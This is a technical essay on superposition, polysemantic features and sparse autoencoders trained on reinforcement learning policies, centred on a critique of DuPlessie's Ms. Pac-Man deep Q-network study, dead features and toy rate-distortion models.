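# Superposition and polysemantic features in sparse autoencoders trained on reinforcement learning policies

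## Superposition, polysemantic features and sparse autoencoders in trained agents

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks trained on the internal activity of larger ones. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers, nearly all non-zero, and a single number rarely means anything a person could name. An SAE converts the list into a longer one with only a few non-zero entries, and researchers hope each entry will stand for one recognisable thing. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does from its internal computations, and most of the evidence for it comes from language models.

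Few studies have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained SAEs on agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and found little earlier research of the kind. Another direct attempt, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), studied an agent that solves a box-pushing puzzle. The agent's own units were about as easy to interpret as the SAE's features, or easier.

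### What a policy network computes

The policy is the part of an agent that maps what it observes to an action, or to scores for the possible actions. DuPlessie's agents observe one game screen at a time, as a 3 × 210 × 160 array of numbers (colour × height × width). Three convolutional layers scan the screen for local patterns and condense it. Fully connected layers then turn the result into 512 numbers and finally into nine, one for each joystick position: four straight directions, four diagonals and the centre. The network has no memory, so it can use only what is on the current screen. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it produces for one input. DuPlessie's SAEs learn to reconstruct the 512-number activation just before the output.

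Agents differ in what their output numbers represent. A value-based agent, such as the deep Q-network in Ms. Pac-Man, estimates the total future reward from taking each action now and picks the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient agent outputs preferences, converts them into probabilities and samples an action from them. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method.

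This difference affects how to interpret the hidden layers. A Q-network's scores are amounts of reward, so its activations have to encode how good the whole situation is, even though adding ten points to all nine scores wouldn't change the move. A policy-gradient agent's choice depends only on the differences between its preferences, so its activations could in principle leave out the overall value. However, many such agents compute a separate value estimate from the same layers, so their activations have to encode it too.

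### Superposition and interference

Interpreting a layer one unit (neuron) at a time often fails because a unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such units are called polysemantic, and units that respond to a single concept are called monosemantic. A "concept" here is a property of the situation or of the agent's action.

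Superposition is the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons. A network may store more concepts than a layer has dimensions by giving each one a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network trained to compress five concepts, which varied in importance to the training loss, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

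Picture five arrows of length one running from the centre of a plane to the corners of that pentagon. Neighbouring arrows lie 72° apart and overlap by 0.31 (the cosine of the angle); arrows two corners apart overlap by −0.81. To read off how strongly a concept is present, multiply the activation by that concept's arrow. If concept 1 alone is present at strength 1, its reading is 1, as it should be, but the absent concepts read 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. This spill from one concept into the reading of another is interference. Written out, with f for the strengths and w for the arrows, the activation is h = f₁w₁ + … + f₅w₅, and the reading of concept i is

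fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two readings of −0.81. A small negative offset before the ReLU removes the two readings of 0.31 as well, but it also shrinks the true reading. No arrangement avoids the overlaps. For d directions of length one in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least d(d − m)/m, according to the survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. For five directions in a plane, this minimum is 7.5, which equals the pentagon's total.

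Training can still favor sharing a dimension because it can produce less error than dropping a concept. The same survey shows this with two concepts stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other. A positive h means the first concept is present, and a negative h means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the decoder reads both as absent. This happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p². Storing only the first concept gives an expected error of p, because the decoder misses the second whenever it is present. Sharing therefore has the lower expected error whenever p is below one half. For concepts present 5% of the time, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it.

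The sum depends on the two concepts being independent. Concepts that never occur together can share the number without loss, while concepts that usually occur together cannot share it this way at all, so co-occurrence matters as much as rarity. The decoder also matters, because a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled concept) can recover at most half the variance of either concept from h, however rare the two become. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

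Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues. A set of concepts is in superposition if every concept's direction overlaps with at least one other in the set, and if a single decoder can recover the strength of each concept to within a stated tolerance. The first condition refers to directions rather than neurons because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two concepts each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated together by 45°, both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation gives each concept its own neuron again.

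Polysemantic neurons can also arise in training even when a layer has enough dimensions to give each concept its own. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights happened to place several concepts on one neuron, and pressure towards sparse activity kept them there. Bricken and colleagues give a case in which mixing concepts lowers the loss. A single neuron can only be on or off, and four mutually exclusive concepts each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model has to guess among three words three quarters of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

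They add that this advantage comes with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words, and may vanish under squared error. Q-networks learn by regression, which resembles squared-error training, while policy-gradient agents learn from log-probabilities, which is closer to cross-entropy. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to assume that both kinds of agent mix concepts to the same degree.

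Neurons that respond to several things do not prove superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability. They still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, and they note that SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so that one quantity, such as the gripper's action, spreads over several coordinates.

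### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a code z, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ of the activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code has more entries than the activation (2,048 versus 512 for Ms. Pac-Man). Each row of the matrix W_enc is a template, and the corresponding entry of z grows as the activation matches it better. When the offset b_enc is negative, it acts as a threshold that sets the entries for weak matches to exactly zero, the same way interference is filtered out in the pentagon. The offset b_dec shifts the origin, so the code describes departures from a fixed baseline. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and each entry of the code, together with its column, makes up one SAE feature.

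Training adjusts all four sets of numbers to reduce

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The reconstruction loss, on the left, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy, and it keeps the code from throwing information away. The L1 penalty, on the right, adds up the sizes of all entries in the code, so that every active feature costs something and the cheapest faithful code has few of them. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. A count of the active entries would express the aim more directly, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the slope of such a count is zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent needs a slope. They also explain why most SAEs hold the decoder's columns at length one. Without that rule the SAE could halve every entry of the code and double every column, which leaves the copy unchanged and cuts the penalty in half with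 no gain in sparsity.

The L1 penalty also shrinks entries that should be large. TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty, keeping only the k largest entries of the code and setting the rest to zero. With a fixed k, however, a nearly empty game screen gets as many active features as a crowded one. DuPlessie used k = 50. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) used k = 64 on a robot policy, also with 2,048 features, and took the activations from 500 rollouts (recorded runs). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train VLAs on demonstrations, so results on them are indirect evidence about agents that learned from reward.

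Neither version of the loss has a term for concepts. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* argues that concepts will emerge anyway, because both terms stay small when each feature follows one quantity. Each quantity is present in only a few activations, and a single direction can reconstruct it wherever it appears. But a low loss does not guarantee one concept per feature, and in some toy models the best possible code provably mixes concepts. The loss also does not measure what the agent does with its activations. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an agent that has to work out hidden rules in a game, adds a third term, the squared error of a linear map that predicts the agent's action scores from the code, with a weight of 0.1. This term favours features that matter for behaviour, and it may also favour features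 that line up with actions.

### Four explanations for a polysemantic SAE feature

Researchers train SAEs to undo polysemanticity, so a polysemantic SAE feature needs explaining. DuPlessie found one in Ms. Pac-Man, feature 63, which fires in two situations with no evident connection. A feature like this has four candidate explanations.

- The network itself stores two concepts along one direction. This is superposition taken to its limit, where the overlap is total, and no SAE on that layer can separate the two because the activation gives no sign of which one is present.
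- The SAE merged two directions that the network keeps apart. It may have had too few features available, or the loss may have been lower with one feature doing the work of two.
- The feature follows an action that several situations share. It looks mixed to someone who sorts the screens by what they show, and single to someone who sorts them by what the agent does next.
- The human has not found the common concept. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts with no natural description in human terms, and an agent that learned from reward alone had no reason to adopt ours.

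These explanations need different tests. If the network stores both concepts along one direction, a larger SAE trained on the same layer will also mix them. If the larger SAE separates them, that suggests the first SAE merged them. If a feature follows an action, ablating it (removing its contribution and measuring how the output changes) should shift the agent's scores in the same way in every situation where the feature fires. A missing concept is the hardest to test, because the only way is to propose a description and check it against new rollouts, and a failed description gives little evidence about the next one. More than one explanation can be true at once.

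### Where agents differ from language models as subjects

A trained agent's own behaviour produces the training data for its SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from eight billion samples of human-written text, which did not depend on what the model would have written. DuPlessie had each finished agent play 20,000 more games and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. DuPlessie switched off purely random moves, so the only source of variety was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. Situations that the agent avoids, and the combinations of concepts that arise in them, therefore rarely appear in the data.

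An agent's choice of actions can shape superposition in its network before any SAE is trained on it. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task in which the agent first chooses branch S or branch E and then has to report the values of two concepts out of three. Under S, concept 3 comes with either 1 or 2, but 1 and 2 never come together. Under E, concept 1 comes with either 2 or 3. The layer has two dimensions. For an agent that always chooses S, every optimal code puts concepts 1 and 2 on the same line and concept 3 at right angles, which loses no reward on S. On E, concepts 1 and 2 occur together half the time and interfere, so E earns −0.5 against 0 for S, although an agent that refitted its code to E would earn 0.5 there. The agent therefore keeps avoiding E, the only branch whose data would lead it to represent concepts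 1 and 2 separately.

They prove that the trap can persist even when each concept is equally frequent under both choices, so matching frequencies does not rule it out. Their theorems cover small, mostly linear models, but in experiments with PPO, agents that initially favored different actions also developed different patterns of interference at the same capacity. An SAE trained on a trapped agent's rollouts would inherit the merged direction, and its training data would show no harm from the merger.

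Successive frames are strongly correlated. DuPlessie's agents choose a move only on every fifth frame, because the best move seldom changes from one frame to the next, and with repeated actions the game can run for 15 or 20 frames before the agent can respond. Even the frames on which it chooses look much alike. A million activations from an agent may therefore cover far fewer distinct situations, and the frames on which a feature activates most strongly may all come from a few seconds of one game. Those frames will look consistent, so a second meaning that appears elsewhere is easy to miss. For 500 robot rollouts, the effective sample size is closer to 500 than to the number of frames.

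The Ms. Pac-Man agent chooses among nine joystick positions, while a language model chooses among many thousands of words or pieces of words. The agent's nine action scores are weighted sums of the 512 numbers in the layer below, so at most nine independent directions in that 512-dimensional space affect the move. Very different screens can lead to the same move, so a network loses little by representing them alike just before the output.

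*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts the SAE features of language models by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output. Features of the second kind are fairly easy to recognise in a language model because one can read the words they make more likely. An action such as "up and to the right" doesn't show why the agent chose it, and neither do robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also warns against assuming that SAE features in robot policies will be perfectly disentangled.

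## Ms. Pac-Man: a feature that fires in two unrelated situations

DuPlessie picked Ms. Pac-Man because a player has many things to keep track of and only a few of them matter at any moment. Superposition should be strongest in that situation, so an SAE should have features to separate. The game has no randomness of its own, and the ghosts' movements depend only on the player's earlier moves, so even a small network could memorise one good sequence of joystick positions instead of responding to the screen. DuPlessie therefore added noise during training. Whenever the game did not repeat the agent's last action, the agent had a chance of making a random move. That chance started at 20% and fell to 5% by halfway through training.

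Twenty-four deep Q-networks, each with fewer than 880,000 parameters, trained for 20,000 games apiece. Their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Most learned recognisable tactics, such as heading for a power-up when in danger (a power-up lets Ms. Pac-Man eat ghosts for a limited time). Even the best networks often failed to dodge ghosts that were easy to avoid.

DuPlessie then trained a separate SAE for each agent and counted how often each feature fired over 2,500 games. Features that never fired counted as dead. DuPlessie expected features that fire on more than about 10% of frames, or on fewer than about 0.1%, to be uninterpretable. For several features in between, he checked whether the screens that activate the feature share something a person could name, and whether the feature's effect on the agent's move makes sense for those screens. Most passed, but "a large minority"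 did not. DuPlessie gives no counts, so we can't tell from the study how common two-peaked features are.

### Features with one purpose and a feature with two

Feature 748 fires on 7.97% of frames. It activates most strongly when Ms. Pac-Man is leaving the bottom-right corner after collecting the power-up there. Ablation shows that it lowers the scores for down and right and raises those for several upward and leftward moves. This makes sense because the agent has already collected many of the points on the right. DuPlessie calls feature 748 an excellent example of an interpretable feature with one purpose.

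However, that description covers only the strongest activations. The feature fires on about one frame in 13, which is frequent for such a specific moment, and the weaker activations may come from other situations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a misleading description from a language model. One feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "fires on *stop*" scored highly because the scoring method hardly penalised descriptions for being too broad. A fair test needs to measure both the share of the feature's activations that match the description and the share of matching inputs on which the feature fires. DuPlessie reports neither for feature 748.

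Feature 63 fires on 0.56% of frames and activates strongly in two situations. In the more common one, Ms. Pac-Man is heading for the power-up in the top-right corner, and the feature raises the score for moving up and to the right. In the other, a ghost she could eat is in the upper right, and the feature raises the score for right, lowers the score for left, and slightly lowers the score for up. DuPlessie suggests that this keeps the agent from turning away from the ghost. The feature's firing rate is well inside the range that DuPlessie considers promising, so a moderate firing rate does not guarantee that a feature represents a single concept.

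DuPlessie's earlier *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* studied one network, an agent that averaged 2,227 points, using the same game, SAE design and kind of judgement. Feature 55, which fires on 1.05% of frames, activates when Ms. Pac-Man is travelling left along the bottom of the maze, and it discourages turning around. DuPlessie's 2024 slides of the same title paraphrase the feature as advice for someone heading to the bottom-left power-up.

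Feature 1410 fires on 2.39% of frames, only while the player is losing the last life. It pushes the agent up and to the right, although the game ignores the joystick at that point. DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept of losing the last life even though this brought no benefit during training, and that the network must hold the concept in superposition.

Neither conclusion follows. A Q-network learns by regressing its scores towards the reward it receives plus its own estimate of future reward. After the last life is lost, there is no more reward to come, so the correct scores are close to zero. A network that recognises this moment makes smaller errors in training, even though the concept is useless for playing. If this is why the network learned it, feature 1410 should lower all nine scores together, and the reported push between directions may be a minor side effect.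 Finding the feature is not evidence of superposition either, since SAEs also find features where there is no superposition.

### Two peaks as a test for superposition

By DuPlessie's criterion, if a feature served several purposes, the set of screens that activate it would have several peaks. On a map of those screens that places similar ones close together, a feature for one concept should produce one cluster, while a feature that merges two unrelated concepts should produce two, with few screens between them.

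Ablating the feature in each cluster then shows whether it affects the action scores differently. Different effects suggest that the feature represents two concepts. If the effect is the same, the feature may represent an action common to both clusters or a shared property that has not been identified.

The result depends on which screens count as similar. A person will tend to sort Ms. Pac-Man screens by where things are in the maze. A feature for "a ghost is about to catch me" would fire all over the maze, so it would look like many clusters although it has one meaning. One cluster can also hide two concepts that nearly always occur together. For example, "leaving the bottom-right corner after a power-up" combines a place, a direction of travel and a recent event, which may coincide because of the agent's habits.

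Researchers have automated this sorting for language models. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that samples text on which a feature activates highly, converts each sample into a vector representing its meaning, and clusters the vectors. The user fixes the number of clusters in advance, so the method will split even a single-concept feature, and someone still has to judge whether the clusters differ.

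*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) measures similarity in a way that would suit agents better. It multiplies each entry of the activation feeding into a neuron by the neuron's weight for that entry. The result shows which parts of the input made the neuron fire. The method then merges examples into groups until the groups are further apart than a set threshold, so the number of groups depends on the data.

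The same calculation would work for feature 63, using the 512-number activation and the feature's row of the encoder. If the power-up screens and the ghost screens activate the feature through different units, the network represents them differently and the SAE has merged them. If they activate it through the same units, the feature may be responding to something the network represents in both situations. This test would measure similarity from the network's activations instead of relying on a person's judgment, and it needs no new training.

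### Which layer the autoencoder reads

Feature 63's two ablation effects are puzzling given what lies between the SAE and the action scores. The network ends in three fully connected layers that produce 512, 512 and nine numbers. DuPlessie writes in one place that the SAE reconstructs the activations of the "final layer" and in another that it reads the "second-to-last" layer. The final layer has only nine outputs, so it cannot produce the 512-number activation that the SAE reads. In the earlier study's agent, the SAE reads the network "after all nonlinearities", which is the last 512-number layer. The study of 24 agents uses the same design, so its SAEs probably read that layer too.

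After that layer, only a linear map remains. With h for the activation, W for the last weight matrix and c for its offsets, the nine action scores are

q = W h + c.

Feature 63 adds z₆₃d₆₃ to the SAE's copy of h, where z₆₃ is its strength and d₆₃ its column of the decoder. Removing that contribution changes the scores by

Δq = −z₆₃ W d₆₃.

The product W d₆₃ is a fixed list of nine numbers. A stronger activation scales the list up but cannot change which scores rise, which fall, or in what proportion. DuPlessie makes this point in the earlier study, where a feature's effect is constant except that it scales with its activation. On that account, feature 63 cannot push the agent one way on power-up screens and another way on ghost screens. It may have seemed to for several reasons.

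- **One effect, two descriptions.** "Up and to the right" is a joystick position of its own, separate from "up" and from "right". A single list that raises up-right and right, lowers left, and lowers up a little would fit both of DuPlessie's descriptions. The same push also produces different movement in different places, because the game ignores a direction that runs into a wall and keeps Ms. Pac-Man going as before.
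- **The ablation procedure.** TopK keeps 50 entries. If DuPlessie removed feature 63 before this selection, the 51st-largest entry would have taken its place, and that entry would differ between the two kinds of screen. The measured change would then include the effect of the replacement. DuPlessie does not describe the procedure in enough detail to rule this out.
- **A ReLU on the output.** DuPlessie writes that all layers used a ReLU. If that includes the output, a score already at zero cannot fall, and part of a push can disappear on some screens. This would contradict the phrase "after all nonlinearities".
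- **A different layer.** If the SAE reads the earlier of the two 512-number layers, a further ReLU layer follows it, and a feature's effect can depend on which units are active.

Multiplying W by column 63 gives nine numbers that would distinguish a single fixed effect from the others. DuPlessie does not report this calculation.

Ablation is also a weaker test here because the map from this layer to the scores is linear. Every feature therefore has one fixed effect on the scores, even a feature that merges five unrelated concepts. Feature 748's consistent effect is thus not evidence that it has one purpose. For feature 63, only the screens can provide evidence of two concepts. Ablation can only show whether the feature's effect, "go right", is useful on both kinds of screen. It plausibly is, and in that case feature 63 may correspond to an action, as some features in robot policies do.

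Ablation can still have different effects on the agent's behaviour. The same change in scores alters the chosen move only if it closes the gap between the best score and the next best, and that gap varies from screen to screen. Measuring these effects would require playing new games with the feature removed. DuPlessie reports changes in the scores but no such games.

### Whether dead features are spare capacity

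Between 70% and 85% of the 2,048 features in DuPlessie's SAEs are dead, so DuPlessie argues that the SAE had room to give each concept its own feature if that had been beneficial. DuPlessie therefore rules out the usual explanation for a two-peaked feature like feature 63, which is that the SAE is too small. DuPlessie leaves the actual cause open and calls for more research.

The argument assumes that training can put a dead feature to use, but it generally can't do so directly. Gradient descent adjusts a feature's weights according to how a small change in them would affect the loss. If the feature is off for every input, a small change has no effect, so its weights stay where they are. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a feature can die in a TopK SAE. Either its match with the activation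 is negative on every input, or it is positive but never among the k largest. Such a feature comes back only if other parts of the SAE change.

Researchers therefore add steps to revive dead features. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the weights of dead features to point toward the inputs the SAE reconstructed worst. Gao and colleagues initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead features on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Without these steps, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' SAEs died and reconstruction was substantially worse. With them, only 7% were dead in a 16-million-feature SAE trained on GPT-4.

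DuPlessie mentions Bricken and colleagues' method for reviving dead features when discussing earlier work but does not describe using it on the Ms. Pac-Man SAEs. DuPlessie compares these SAEs with language-model SAEs in which dead and very rarely active features together made up 10–50% of the total, but that figure comes from Bricken and colleagues, who revived features. The high share of dead features in Ms. Pac-Man may therefore reflect the training procedure as much as reinforcement learning. The procedure is unlikely to be the whole cause, though, because Simon and colleagues could train SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, while the same settings left most features dead on many protein and vision models.

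They trace much of the difference to the average activation. Before training, a feature's match with an activation h is the sum of two parts: its match with the average activation μ, which is the same for every input, and its match with h − μ, which varies. If μ is large compared with the variation, the constant part decides everything. Features pointing away from μ never fire, and among the rest the same few features always win the TopK selection. The share of features dead at the start is approximately

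Φ(t − C/γ),

where γ is the size of μ divided by the size of the variation, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, t depends on the share of features that TopK keeps, and C depends on the number of inputs tested. For 50 out of 2,048 features t is 1.97, and C is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. Death rates of 70% and 85% then correspond to γ of about 3 and 4.6.

A value in that range is possible for a Q-network. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so their average is above zero, and the scores have to include the reward the agent can expect on almost any screen. But the formula describes an untrained SAE. In experiments by Simon and colleagues on synthetic data, with γ of 5 or less, the SAE's offset learned about 99% of μ within roughly 200,000 training steps, and most features recovered. A large average could therefore explain dead features in a trained SAE only if γ were higher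 or the training were short. DuPlessie reports neither the number of training steps nor the offset's starting value, but anyone with the activations could compute γ in minutes.

Simon and colleagues' results on ESM3, a protein model, show the drawback of dead features. The researchers counted how many of 187 known biological concepts each SAE captured in at least one feature.

| SAE on ESM3 | Features | Concepts captured |
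|---|---|---|
| Offset starts at zero | 2,048 | 61 |
| Offset starts at zero | 8,192 | 73 |
| Offset starts at the average activation | 2,048 | 100 |

Starting the offset at the average activation keeps features alive, and it helped more than making the SAE four times larger. The resulting features were also more monosemantic. Training a larger SAE could therefore be a misleading test of feature 63, because most of the added features might also die. A better test would be to retrain the 2,048-feature SAE with a centred offset and a revival loss, then check whether power-up screens and ghost screens activate separate features.

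Even that might not produce a clear answer. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, found that dead features increased when the code was very sparse, despite a loss term meant to revive them. Many of these features still fired occasionally, which the researchers took as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Training can therefore miss an improvement that exists, so DuPlessie's argument rules out a shortage of features on paper but not a shortage of features that training could use.

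Even with usable spare features, the autoencoder might not learn a separate feature for each situation. The code with the lowest loss may mix the two situations, or the policy network may store both along one direction.

### What the firing rates imply

TopK activates 50 features on every frame, so the 2,048 features each fire on 2.4% of frames on average. DuPlessie points out that dead features raise the average for the others. With 85% dead, the 307 live features fire on 16% of frames on average. With 70% dead, the 614 live features fire on 8%. The average exceeds DuPlessie's 10% limit for interpretable features when fewer than 500 are live, and 17 of the 24 SAEs have fewer than 512 live features.

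Most live features can be below the limit even when the average is above it. If 400 features are live and 30 of them fire on 80% of frames, those 30 take up an average of 24 of the 50 places. The other 370 share the remaining 26, so they fire on about 7% of frames on average. DuPlessie's plots show a similar pattern, with some very dense features and a large group in the promising range. Simon and colleagues also found a mixture of features that are nearly always on and features that are always off when the average activation was large.

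Because the total is fixed, the places left over on a quiet screen go to the best of the weak matches. With a few hundred live features to choose from, those matches may be poor, and they could make a feature appear to have several meanings. This probably does not explain feature 63, which activates strongly on both kinds of screen, but it could easily affect feature 748, which fires on 8% of frames and whose description is based on the strongest of them.

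Fifty active features may also be a lot for this layer. Gao and colleagues found that as k approaches the layer's width, reconstruction becomes trivial and features become dense. Fifty is far below the width of 512, but a Q-network may use only a small part of its width. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) measured how many independent directions account for 99% of the spread in a Q-network's last hidden layer. For Atari agents trained on recorded games, it was often between 20 and 100 out of 512. If DuPlessie's agents are similar, k = 50 is about the number of directions the SAE has to describe, and the sparsity rule does little to make it learn separate concepts. DuPlessie's agents gathered their own data as they learned, so they may use more directions.

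The same measurement is needed to judge superposition, because comparing the number of live features with the number of neurons isn't enough. If an SAE has 400 live features on a 512-unit layer but the activations occupy only 100 dimensions, the features must overlap a great deal, even though there are fewer features than neurons.

### Live features and game score

The main result of DuPlessie's *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models* (2025) is that the best agents' SAEs had an intermediate number of live features, 400–550, while SAEs with the fewest or the most tended to belong to weak agents. DuPlessie proposes that this range may be the "true" number of features needed for the game, given the size of the network. Alternatively, the slides suggest that a strong bias against superposition could hold the count near the layer's 512 units, or that the SAEs could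 be failing to generalise.

The statistical evidence is weak. A quadratic curve through the 24 points has an R² of 0.332, or 0.268 after adjustment for the number of fitted terms, with p = 0.0146. By the adjusted figure, knowing the live count narrows the spread of scores by about 14%. The p-value comes from a test of the whole curve against no relationship at all, so it does not establish the bend that the idea of an optimal number depends on. DuPlessie also fitted and evaluated the curve on the same 24 agents, and justifying the word "predict" in the paper's title would require testing it on agents that were not used in the fit.

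Game length may distort the count too. DuPlessie trained and tested every SAE on a fixed number of games. Weak agents probably die sooner, which would leave their SAEs with fewer frames to learn from and their features with fewer chances to fire. Using the same number of frames for each agent would remove this problem.

A low count may also have more to do with the agent's network than with the game. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues found in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the share of inactive units grows steadily as deep Q-networks train. These units mostly stay inactive, and deleting them doesn't affect play. The main cause appears to be that a Q-network's training targets keep changing, because they depend on its own estimates. In the paper's image classification experiments, inactive units became rarer with fixed labels and more common with repeatedly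 reshuffled labels.

Researchers still lack a full theory of why networks lose the ability to learn in this way, according to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), but the loss is associated with poor play. Kumar and colleagues found that scores generally fell as the number of directions in use dropped. When a network has many silent units and uses few directions, its SAE has less to describe. This alone could produce the low-count, low-score end of DuPlessie's curve, but it would not explain why the highest counts also occur in weak agents.

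*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) gives some support to the idea that each game needs a certain number of features. Norton trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, and counted how many of the 64 units in the next layer were active. Pong agents used 1–11, Breakout agents 19–26 and Space Invaders agents about 42. Three Pong agents trained the same way used 5, 7 and 11 units, and the one with 5 scored lowest. But when the convolutional layers could also learn, 55–64 units were active under matched conditions. The count therefore depends on how the network learns as well as on the game, and DuPlessie's convolutional layers all learned.

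## A toy model in which the best autoencoder mixes concepts

An SAE can mix concepts even when it has as many features as there are concepts, because mixing them can lower the loss. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, worked out when this happens. Their proofs and simulations use artificial data whose true concepts they chose themselves, and they did not test any agents.

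### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

In the toy model, each concept has a direction of length one in activation space. A concept is either present or absent, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present. If those directions are at right angles, the activation determines exactly which concepts are present. Apart from the directions, the data depends only on how often each combination of concepts occurs.

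The rate R is the average number of active features per input. The distortion D is the average reconstruction loss. Both names come from information theory, where a sender transmits a short code and a receiver rebuilds the message from it. Mencattini and colleagues add a measure of polysemanticity, P, which compares each feature's direction dᵢ with every true concept direction vⱼ:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ))

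Here m is the number of features. A feature that points exactly along one concept contributes 0. An equal mixture of two concepts at right angles has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of four contributes 0.75. Because the cosine is squared, a feature that points directly away from a concept also counts as monosemantic. P also does not measure how many of the concepts the features cover, so an SAE whose features all point along the same concept has P = 0.

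### An example with two concepts

Suppose two concepts, A and B, have directions at right angles. They occur together in 50% of inputs, A occurs alone in 30%, and B occurs alone in 20%. The SAE has two features and can use only one at a time (TopK with k = 1). A feature either adds its concepts at full strength or stays off, so each missing concept adds 1 to the squared error.

| Features | Error when both present (50%) | Error when A alone (30%) | Error when B alone (20%) | D | R | P |
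|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A+B, A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| A+B, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The SAE with one feature per concept makes an error on half the inputs. The SAE with a joint feature and a separate feature for A without B makes an error only when B is alone, so it reconstructs better with fewer active features. Training an SAE only to reconstruct would therefore favor the mixed features, even though each concept has its own direction.

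The features {A, B} fail when A and B occur together, and the mixed features {A+B, A} fail when B occurs alone. The mixed features are therefore better if A and B occur together more often than B occurs alone.

The correlation between A and B doesn't determine whether mixing them is best. A is present in 80% of inputs and B in 70%, so if they were independent they would coincide in 56%. They coincide in only 50%, so they are negatively correlated, yet mixing is still better. Now suppose that A and B coincide in 2% of inputs and that each is alone in 3%. They coincide eight times as often as chance would predict, but separate features are better, with a distortion of 0.02 against 0.03. Mencattini and colleagues make the same point and call earlier explanations based on correlation "at best a proxy".

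The result also depends on the cap on active features. If the SAE could use two features at once, {A, B} would reconstruct every input perfectly, and mixing concepts would have no advantage.

### The price of monosemanticity

Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem concerns the lowest rate an SAE can reach while keeping D and P below chosen limits. Lowering the limit on P can only shrink the set of allowed SAEs, so it can never reduce the rate needed for a given distortion or the lowest distortion possible at a given rate.

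This argument needs no assumptions about the data, but it proves little. The researchers write that tightening monosemanticity is "never a free lunch", yet the theorem allows for tightening with no downside, and they acknowledge that this happens for some data.

To measure the cost, they use an identity that holds for monosemantic SAEs:

D + R = average number of concepts present.

Each active feature in such an SAE reproduces one concept that is present, which removes one unit of squared error because the concepts are orthogonal and have length one. Every concept present therefore adds one unit either to the rate or to the distortion.

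In the example, the average number of concepts present is 2 × 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. The features {A, B} have a distortion of 0.5 and a rate of 1, which add up to 1.5. For {A+B, A}, the sum is 1.0, because one active feature can account for two concepts.

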